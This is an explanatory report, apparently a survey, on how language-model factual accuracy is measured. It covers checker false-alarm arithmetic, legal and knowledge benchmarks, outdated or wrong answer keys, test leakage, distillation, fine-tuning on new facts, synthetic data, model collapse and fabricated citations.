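| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |

If 20 claims are false, an editor has to go through 67 flags to find 18 errors, and the checker misses the other two. Wang and colleagues, using a second search, measured a catch rate of 52% and a false alarm rate of 11%. At those rates there would be about 119 flags, and only ten would mark real errors. An editor who finds that nine out of ten flags are wrong may well stop reading them carefully.

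The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between models. If a model makes 20 false claims per 1,000, the checker flags 6.7% of its claims, more than three times the true error rate. If a new model makes only 10, the checker still flags 5.9%, so halving the errors lowers the measured rate by less than one percentage point.

If the checker's own error rates are known, one can correct for them:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

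For the first model this gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%, which is the correct rate. But if the researchers think the false-alarm rate is 6% when it is really 5%, the formula gives 0.8%. To measure the error rate of a very accurate writer, they need to know the checker's error rates very precisely, which takes many reliably labelled claims. Results from Seo and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues suggest that such labels are hard to get.

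A long text can contain errors even when each claim is very likely to be right. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a text with 50 claims has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 99.9% accuracy per claim. Real errors tend to cluster, since one wrong statement often leads to another, so somewhat more texts may be free of errors than this calculation suggests.

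### Checking legal documents

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so a misspelt street name counts as much as a wrong deadline. A law firm, however, cares less about the share of correct claims than about whether a document contains a serious error.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* takes the severity of errors into account. It has AI agents complete 120 legal tasks, such as reviewing the contracts of a company up for sale. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, supplied the tasks. Three AI judges from different developers grade each document the agents produce against a list of criteria, and each judge gives credit only if it finds that the document meets every criterion. A separate check compares the document with the task's source files. A *material* hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, cancels all credit for the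 task, but minor errors do not affect the score.

| Model | Score | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

Muse Spark met more of the criteria than any other model among the top 15 entries, but it also had the most material hallucinations. A lawyer grading only for coverage of the required points would have rated it best. The original version of the test, which Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced in July, used a single judge and had no hallucination check. Artificial Analysis added the check after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer.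 The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study had penalised factual errors much less than lawyers did, but they had no legal training and no clients who might sue them.

The scores are low mostly because a document has to meet every criterion to count. If criteria were independent, a model that meets 94.4% of them would meet all 27 on a list only about 21% of the time. A score of 20.8% could therefore come from documents that are nearly complete and might need only a little more work.

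A rule that cancels all credit for one material error also makes false alarms more harmful. If a checker wrongly reports a material error in one of every 1,000 true claims, about 18% of flawless documents with 200 claims would lose all their credit. Artificial Analysis counts only "upheld" flags, which suggests that a second review removes some of these false alarms.

Harvey also checks its own products claim by claim. In its *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations*, a system of models splits an answer into factual claims and compares each one with the source documents. A fixed set of files makes this easier than checking against the web, because the evidence does not change during the test. But the test only measures whether the answer is faithful to the files. If the files include a superseded version of a contract, an answer that repeats its terms can still pass.

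## What do published accuracy scores show, and how long do they stay valid?

Checking long texts claim by claim is slow, so most published accuracy scores come from short questions with one right answer. Artificial Analysis publishes one such test, AA-Omniscience. Its first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

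A program built on language models wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were too easy or ambiguous. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer key gives 24.8. A grading model counts "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain as not attempted. The models under test have no web search and are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

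### Three scores from the same answers

Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from these grades:

accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so it can be much higher than the share of all its answers that are wrong. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the accuracy, so the model answered 12% of the questions wrongly. It was partially correct or abstained on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, though the rounding of the published scores allows anything from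 51 to 63%. Of the answers that were fully right or wrong, 12 out of 91, or 13%, were wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. What this means for a user depends on how often the model is right.

| Accuracy, if the hallucination rate is 4% | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Wrong answers, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 26% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
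| 79% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

A model that knows very little can get an excellent rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed for the first version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. If a model with that rate got 1% of the questions right, about half of its answers would be wrong.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it has 60 right, 30 wrong and 10 declined. The rate rises to 75%, although the model makes no new errors.

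Something similar happened between two versions of Claude. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. The share of all questions answered wrongly rose only from about 22% to 24%, and the net score stayed level.

TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model and correctly explained that it concerns questions the model cannot answer. Artificial Analysis gave the model an accuracy of 54%, so the 91% applies to the other 46% of questions, and the model answered about 42% of all the questions wrongly. A reader who sees only the 91% may think that nine answers in ten are false. Even 42% is a lot, but Jackson and colleagues intended the questions to be ones that only experts could answer. None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary use.

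### A year of results

When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The top-scoring models changed quickly after that.

| Date | Question set | Highest net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | version 1 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) |
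| April 2026 | version 1 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| September 2026 | version 1 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| December 2026 | version 1.1 | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The most accurate model often did not have the highest net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but Grok 4 answered about 39% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. In Artificial Analysis' April *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 answered about 57% correctly but had a net score of only 20, so it must have answered about 37% wrongly.

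The last row uses version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, which has a different set of 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that most models could answer and the 600 it had published earlier, added new ones, and corrected errors. The grading model also changed. The company warns against comparing scores across versions, but most models score lower on version 1.1. Easier questions therefore probably don't explain the jump from 44 to 67, which might have been larger on the old set.

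Small differences between the leading models mean less. Fable 5.2's net score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, because the test's 3,000 questions are only a sample of those that could have been included. At lower effort settings, the model scored 65 and 64. The margin is somewhat smaller when comparing two models, because both answer the same questions.

A score can also change without a new model or a new version of the test. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a net score of 40, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55%. The September figures for the same model imply a net score of about 43. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because Jackson and colleagues found almost no variation when they repeated the test ten times on a sample of models. The settings may have changed. When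 a question triggers a safety filter, Anthropic's system can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the company's tests in June, so a score published for Fable 5 partly reflects answers from Opus 4.8.

### Memory, search, documents and images

A test of a model's memory doesn't show how well it reads a document or uses a search engine. Google DeepMind (2025) launched *FACTS*, which combines four tests, in December 2025 and published 3,513 of the questions. Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, keeps the rest private and runs the tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four tests and gives the first results. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark results, and the newsletter The Aggregate Digest report newer leaders for March 2026.

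| Part | Task | Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025 | Claude 4.5 Opus, December 2025 | Highest score, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Answer from memory | 76.4% | 30.6% | 78.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Search | Answer using a search engine | 83.8% | 73.2% | 85.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Grounding | Answer from a supplied document | 69.0% | 62.1% | 76.2% (GPT-5.2) |
| Multimodal | Answer about an image | 46.1% | 39.2% | 46.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

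The March scores predate Fable 5 and GPT-6, so they are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. Comparing the columns still shows how much the gap between two models can change with a search engine. Claude 4.5 Opus was 46 points behind Gemini 3 Pro when both answered from memory, but only 11 points behind when both could search.

The overall FACTS score is the average accuracy on the four parts, which gives no credit for declining to answer. On the memory questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 30.6% correctly, declined 5.1% and got about 64% wrong. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly, declined 67.6% and got about 16% wrong. FACTS ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash well above GPT-5 mini on these questions, but AA-Omniscience's net score would reverse the order. This difference in scoring may be one reason why Claude 4.1 Opus led AA-Omniscience in November 2025 but came eleventh on FACTS a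 month later.

Google's models did well on Google's test, and a Gemini model does much of the grading. For the memory questions, Cheng and colleagues compared that grader with a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the rankings stayed the same. They also dropped every question from the search part that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which may even have put Gemini at a disadvantage.

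The low scores on images may partly reflect a strict grader. An answer passes only if the grader finds that it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. Cheng and colleagues compared the grader's judgments with people's. The grader accepted only 64% of the answers that people considered complete enough, and found no contradiction in 82% of the answers in which people found none. A flawless model would score about 53% if those rates applied to it and the two kinds of grading mistake were independent. A flawless answer is probably easier to grade than a typical one, so the real maximum should be higher. Still, a score of 46.9% does not show that the model gets more than half of all images wrong.

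The memory part of FACTS adapts its grading scheme from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. Google researchers later made a smaller version, SimpleQA Verified, with 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates and questions with unreliable answer keys, so scores on the two sets are not interchangeable.

These tests barely measure whether a model is up to date. The memory part of FACTS includes only facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date, such as the US president in 1995. For the search part, three people had to agree that each answer was unlikely to change within five years. In the first version of AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information that first became public in 2025.

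### Answer keys that go out of date

Many researchers still use older tests that include facts that change over time. The answer key of SelfAware, a test from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common outdated answers are in five popular benchmarks.

A language model picked out the questions whose answers can change. A search program then looked up the current answers in July 2025, and a language model compared them with the answer keys. The paper reports high shares of outdated keys, but only among these questions. Multiplying that share by the share of questions whose answers can change gives the share of the whole test that is outdated.

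| Benchmark | Questions whose answers can change | Outdated keys among those | Outdated keys among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

These figures are approximate because a wrong answer from the search program can make a correct answer key look outdated. When people checked a sample of the program's answers, 89.5% were right.

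The shares of outdated keys reported for BoolQ and Natural Questions are doubtful for another reason. They are identical, to two decimal places, to the paper's figures for how often the model Qwen2.5-14B gave current answers on these benchmarks, which may be a copying error. The BoolQ figure also conflicts with other results in the paper. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the changeable BoolQ questions but was wrongly marked down on 17.1% because the key was outdated. On the other 60.7%, its current answer matched the key, so those keys were up to date. If the 77.8% and 17.1% figures come from the same run, at most 39% of the keys for changeable questions can have been outdated, which would be about 5% of the whole test.

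How much an outdated answer key affects a model's score depends on how much the model knows about recent events. Jiang and colleagues tested eight models, from Llama 2 (2023) to several from late 2024. On TruthfulQA questions whose answers can change over time, GPT-4o-mini lost credit for a current answer 23.1% of the time, and Llama-2-7B 11.3%. This lowers GPT-4o-mini's score on the whole benchmark by about 4.5 points and Llama-2-7B's by about 2.2. The outdated key therefore understates the newer model's lead by 2.3 points, and by more if the older model also earned points for outdated answers.

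Outdated passages in test questions can also pull a model toward outdated answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the answer key, but with them, it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often. The outdated documents in Ahmed and colleagues' search experiments had a similar effect.

### Wrong keys and the selection of hard questions

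An answer key can also be wrong from the start. Seo and colleagues found such errors in tests for fact-checkers. Jiang and colleagues cite audits of three reasoning benchmarks that found duplicates, ambiguous wording and implausible answers.

Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. Artificial Analysis does not publish the share of wrong keys in AA-Omniscience, but suppose it is 3%. A model that knows half of the answers would lose about 1.5 points, which would hardly affect its position. Fable 5.2 is marked wrong on 12% of the questions. If it gave the right answer to every question with a wrong key, those questions would account for a quarter of its wrong answers. Correcting the keys would then raise its accuracy from 79% to 82% and its net score from 67 to 73, because each correction adds a point and removes a penalty.

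Test makers usually make a test harder by removing questions that models can already answer, which also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. For the memory part of FACTS, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer. A question with a wrong key nearly always passes this filter, because good models won't match the key. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and 80% of the others can be answered by at least one of the five models. The filter then keeps 1,960 good questions and all 200 bad ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 2% to about 9%.

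FACTS deals with this by having three people verify each memory question and its answer after filtering, and correct or discard the faulty ones. Any test that removes easy questions needs a similar check, including AA-Omniscience, which corrected errors and removed easy questions at the same time for version 1.1.

### Questions that leak into training data

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce the answer key without knowing much else about the subject. Memory tests are supposed to measure facts a model learned from sources such as Wikipedia, not from the test itself. A suspiciously high score is one sign of leakage. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfectly informed model should score about 95%, so a model that scores 99% has probably seen the key.

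Keeping some questions private allows a more direct check for leaks, because models should score higher on the public questions than on the private ones if the public set has leaked. Artificial Analysis compared public and private scores for 86 models on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. The correlation between them was 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower.

This is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems, because the comparison dates from the launch of version 1.1, for which the company had removed the previously published questions. Models that already existed had little or no chance to train on the new public set. The result does show that the public and private questions are about equally hard, so if a model released in 2027 does much better on the public ones, leakage will be a likely cause.

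Later comparisons should also look at each model separately. If ten of the 86 models had gained five points each from leaked questions, the average difference would have shifted by only 0.6 points. The correlation would barely have changed either, because the models' scores are so far apart.

FACTS also has a private set, but its headline score averages the public and private questions. If leaked questions raised a model's public score by ten points, its headline score would rise by about five, and a reader who saw only the headline score could not tell this from real progress. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending even the private questions to its developer's servers, though the answers can stay secret.

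### Saturation and regularly updated tests

A test is *saturated* when the leading models get so many questions right that it no longer separates them. The company removed the saturated questions from AA-Omniscience after eleven months. It also cut CritPt, a physics test that counts towards its overall ranking, from 70 problems to 40, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts.

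A test becomes less useful even before scores reach 100%. Suppose 10% of its questions have answers that change, at a rate of 10% a year. After three years, about 2.6% of all the answers in its key are outdated. These outdated answers alone could reverse the order of the best two models if they score 95% and 97%, but hardly matter if they score 40% and 60%. A test's useful life therefore depends on how fast models improve as well as how fast the facts change. In 2026, models' progress usually limited the useful life of tests of stable facts more than changes in the facts did.

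Regular updates help with outdated answer keys and leaked questions. Jiang and colleagues mention two tests designed this way, RealTimeQA and FreshQA, and FinCutBench adds new financial questions every month. The right interval depends on the subject. If facts change at a rate of 50% a year, a key updated monthly is about 4% outdated just before each update, while one updated yearly is 39% outdated.

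Updating a test also creates problems. Either a person has to confirm each new answer, or a program does it and makes mistakes. Jiang and colleagues' search program was wrong about one answer in ten, so using it to update a test of stable facts could introduce more errors than it removes. New questions can also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a higher score on the next edition may not mean a better model. The best way to check is to run the same models on both editions, as Artificial Analysis did for version 1.1, but this gets harder as developers withdraw their older models.

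For facts that change, an answer key could store the dates between which each answer is correct. The entry for the Fenmark Trust would give Ruth Adeyemi from 2021 to March 2026, and Jonas Weil from then on. The same question could then stay in the test for years, with only its entry in the key to update. A grader could also mark Adeyemi as outdated and Daniel Croft as invented, whereas both would simply be wrong answers in most published accuracy scores.

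## What happens when synthetic text is used as training data or as a source?

A wrong answer in a test's answer key distorts the scores of the models tested on it, but one in training data can do more lasting harm because a model may learn to repeat it. Often another model wrote that answer. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the *teacher*, the model that trains on them the *student*, and the process *distillation*, or *imitation* when the teacher is another company's product.

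### Copying a stronger model's answers

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers then compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written them, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

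The same models did worse than before on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Fine-tuning data | Correct, 7 billion parameters | Correct, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. The imitation models had mostly learned its style. GPT-4 rated 57% of answers as authoritative in tone before imitation training, and 98% after the most training. One imitation model's answer about two machine-learning algorithms had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

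The drop from 20% to 15% may overstate the loss of knowledge. The test required an exact match with a short answer, so a model that had learned to chat could lose credit for a correct reply. The gain in the last row probably came from the models learning to give short answers from knowledge they already had, since few of the 6,000 examples can have contained the answer to a test question.

A student can also learn its teacher's errors in a changed form. In *ErrOPD* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to write an invented item code at one position in a list, and it did so in 18.5% of samples. With one training objective, the student soon learned to write something other than a real code there, but it did not learn the teacher's code. If facts behave the same way, the student of a model that invents charity directors might invent different names instead of repeating Daniel Croft. *Distillation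 Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly before distillation and wrongly afterwards, and attributes many of the errors on knowledge questions to overconfidence copied from the teacher.

None of these experiments tested whether a student model inherits its teacher's knowledge cutoff, but it seems likely for some facts. Suppose a teacher with training data up to January 2026 writes fine-tuning answers in October for a student whose pretraining text runs to September. The student's pretraining text covers Jonas Weil's appointment as director, but its fine-tuning examples name Ruth Adeyemi. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a small model took the current year from its fine-tuning examples, so the student might take the director's name from them too.

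### Training on facts a model does not know

Training on another model's answers can harm a model even when the answers are true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked each question using ten prompts with different sets of examples, and took 17 answers per prompt. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

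The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When it trained only on unknown facts, its test accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after it had learned all the examples. On the test questions it had originally known best, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × known share learned − 8.3 × unknown share learned

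Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. Suppose half the examples are known and half unknown. The formula gives an accuracy of 40.1% when the model has learned all the known examples and a tenth of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all. Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or by removing the unknown examples.

Two years later, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reported the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as the models learned new facts, but stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

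One explanation is that training on unanswerable questions teaches a model to guess. Another is that new facts take up limited storage space. Kaplan and colleagues tested these ideas with invented facts about random codes and about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena". Training on facts such as Bergadena being in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan, and more such facts caused more errors. A million facts about random codes caused almost no errors. The new facts therefore seem to interfere with similar ones already in the model. This explains errors about things the model used to know, but a habit of guessing could still explain errors about things it never knew.

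Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of factual accuracy from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. The loss was smaller on Alpaca, a realistic set of instructions, where ordinary fine-tuning left factual accuracy 2.6 points below its starting level and 7.4 points below the highest level in any run.

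*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing unknown claims from 3,468 training examples. The paper's own method asks the model five questions about each claim before fine-tuning, samples two answers to each, and keeps the claim if the model recalls it consistently. The fine-tuned models then wrote biographies of 500 people. The figures below for unsupported claims are calculated from other figures in the paper.

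| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Without claims the model found improbable | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Without claims the model did not recall consistently | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

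The recall method removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. Becker and colleagues' main score rose from 34% to 76%, but it counts a refusal as fully correct, and refusals account for about 50 of those 76 points. Removing improbable claims raised that score less, but it cut unsupported claims by about a third with almost no loss of supported ones.

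### Checking synthetic training data

A model that writes freely can produce far more errors than the web pages it learned from. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model wrote new documents related to real ones. An AI judge found factual errors in 1.8% of the real documents, 15.1% of the synthetic documents from a smaller run and 8.7% of those from a larger run. Excluding documents that nobody could check, such as diaries, the shares were 2.6%, 23% and 12.7%. The judge had no sources to consult, so it probably missed some errors about obscure subjects. Even so, models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic documents did better on most tests than models trained on real documents alone.

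Developers can reduce such errors by basing each synthetic text on a source. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, describes a training set of almost 80 billion tokens built from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The researchers asked their largest model about 500 subjects from those articles and checked its claims against them. The articles supported 46% of the claims, contradicted 10% and did not settle the rest, so the model was right on 82% of the claims that could be settled. OLMoE, a model with a similar number of active parameters, scored about the same after training on roughly 100 times as much text, taken from the web.

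The result was different for 600 subjects outside the source articles. The model declined to answer 67% of the time, up from 20%, and its precision fell to 62%. OLMoE declined only 7% of the time, and its precision stayed at 81%. Grounding lets developers control which facts a model learns, but it cannot supply facts that are missing from the sources. The model's frequent refusals probably reflect a deliberate choice, since a fifth of the training queries called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer.

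The writing model can also depart from its source. In Yu and Xiong (2026), *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, a small model turned web pages into other formats, such as questions and answers, and only 34.8% of its output was faithful to the page. Training with a reward for faithfulness raised this to 96.1%. However, the same judge provided the reward and measured the improvement. In a separate comparison of names, the share of texts that passed rose less, from 62% to 76%.

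Yu and Xiong also measured how the faithfulness of rewritten text affects a model trained on it. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 50.3% with the faithfulness reward and 48.5% without it. The largest gain was on common-sense questions, but scores on two of the three sets of science questions were slightly lower. These tests are multiple-choice, so they don't measure how often the model would invent a fact in free text.

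Some developers use an AI judge to filter synthetic answers. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) instructs the judge to be strict about factual errors, then adds, "When unsure, lean toward accepting statements unless they contain clear errors." A judge with no information about the Fenmark Trust could therefore accept an answer that names Daniel Croft.

The most accurate training text doesn't always produce the most accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared ways of training Mistral-7B-Instruct to write biographies. When the model was trained on Wikipedia text, 54.9% of its claims were correct. This rose to 69.5% when it was trained on its own biographies after removing the claims Wikipedia didn't support. The best result, 76.6%, came from using a probe of the model's internal activity to filter the claims, even though this left more false claims in the training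 text. The likely reason, which Gekhman and colleagues identified, is that text matching what a model has already learned doesn't train it to state things it hasn't learned.

All these checks have trouble with outdated facts. Suppose that in October 2026 developers check three possible training answers about the Fenmark Trust, using models whose data ends in January.

| Check | Croft (invented) | Adeyemi (outdated) | Weil (current) |
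|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an article from 2025 | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| AI judge told to accept when unsure | possibly accepted | accepted | possibly accepted |
| Consistent recall by the model | probably rejected | accepted | probably rejected |

All three checks accept the outdated answer, and two of them would probably remove the correct one.

### Model collapse and the loss of rare facts

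If each model is trained on text from the previous one, errors and omissions can build up. Researchers call this *model collapse*, but they don't all define it the same way. The definitions in *Context Collapse* (2026) range from any increase in error, compared with training on real data alone, to the loss of rare data or the appearance of content unlike anything in the real data.

Rare facts are especially likely to disappear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), citing 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues, explains that a model writes about rare things less often, so the next model has fewer examples to learn from. For example, suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly, and its output, a corpus of the same size, is the only training text for the next model. A fact that appears once in the original text has a 37% chance (1/*e*) of being missing from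 the next corpus. If it is missing, no later model can learn it.

| Mentions in the original text | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

Real models could lose facts faster, because they often fail to learn something from a single mention.

The loss occurs only if synthetic text replaces the original text. If developers keep the original and add synthetic text to it, every later model can still train on the original mention. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 result that keeping real data alongside accumulated synthetic data can stop the error from growing without limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is inevitable when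 synthetic data completely replace real data, and argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This is consistent with the other results if "collapse" means any increase in error, because error can rise slightly and then level off. A stable average can also hide losses. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got better at the mathematical skills it was already good at and worse at some of its weak ones.

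These results come from theory and controlled training runs, so they don't show that synthetic text on the public web has made commercial models lose rare facts. AA-Omniscience scores have risen steeply since November 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a severe loss of facts in general. But that test would not detect the loss of facts about small charities, and developers select their training text rather than using everything on the web.

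### Fabricated references in research papers

There is better evidence that false synthetic text has entered the scientific record. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for those they hadn't found. Some real works are missing from all three, so the researchers used the share of unmatched references before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the increase above it.

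By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, three archives of papers that mostly have not yet been peer reviewed. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued until December. They checked a 10% sample of PubMed Central, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the estimated total for August.

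The baseline matters because tools that detect fabricated references also make mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which reported that 17% of references in 50 surveys of language-model research were fabricated. Reading the reference lists from the surveys' source files instead gave a rate of about 0.14%. Nearly all of the original figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the references.

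Zhao and colleagues' method may also miss some fabrications, especially those that have already spread. It accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference that other authors copy could count as real.

Chatbots fabricate references at far higher rates than these. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an early test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. The rates in published papers are presumably lower because people supply most of the references and catch some of the false ones. Later checks catch fewer. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also followed bioRxiv papers to publication in journals and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The 85.3%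 figure may be somewhat too high if some of those references were to real works missing from the databases, since editors had no reason to remove them.

### Court filings and web pages

The evidence about court filings consists mainly of individual cases. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) mentions a legal brief, written with a chatbot's help, that cited nonexistent judgments. Zhao and colleagues also cite reports of false content in court filings and government policy papers, but did not count them. A list of known cases would show that the problem exists, but calculating a rate would require the total number of filings. The list would also omit any invented judgment that neither the judge nor the opposing lawyers noticed.

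One chatbot's error could become another chatbot's source. Ahmed and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, because models often abandoned correct answers after reading one outdated document. Several pages that agree may look like independent confirmation even when the same model wrote all of them. None of these studies measured how often search engines return AI-written pages, or how many of those pages are wrong.

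AI-written pages could also make publication dates less useful. Suppose the Fenmark Trust announces in March 2026 that Jonas Weil has replaced Ruth Adeyemi as director. In October, a website uses a model whose data ends in January 2026 to write a profile of the trust, and the profile names Adeyemi as director. A search tool that favours recent pages could then rank the outdated profile above the correct announcement.

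## Can scoring and training be changed to favour true answers over confident guesses?

If models abstained when they didn't know the answer, fewer invented names would end up on websites and in training data, but the usual scoring discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses "September 10" for a birthday it doesn't know has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

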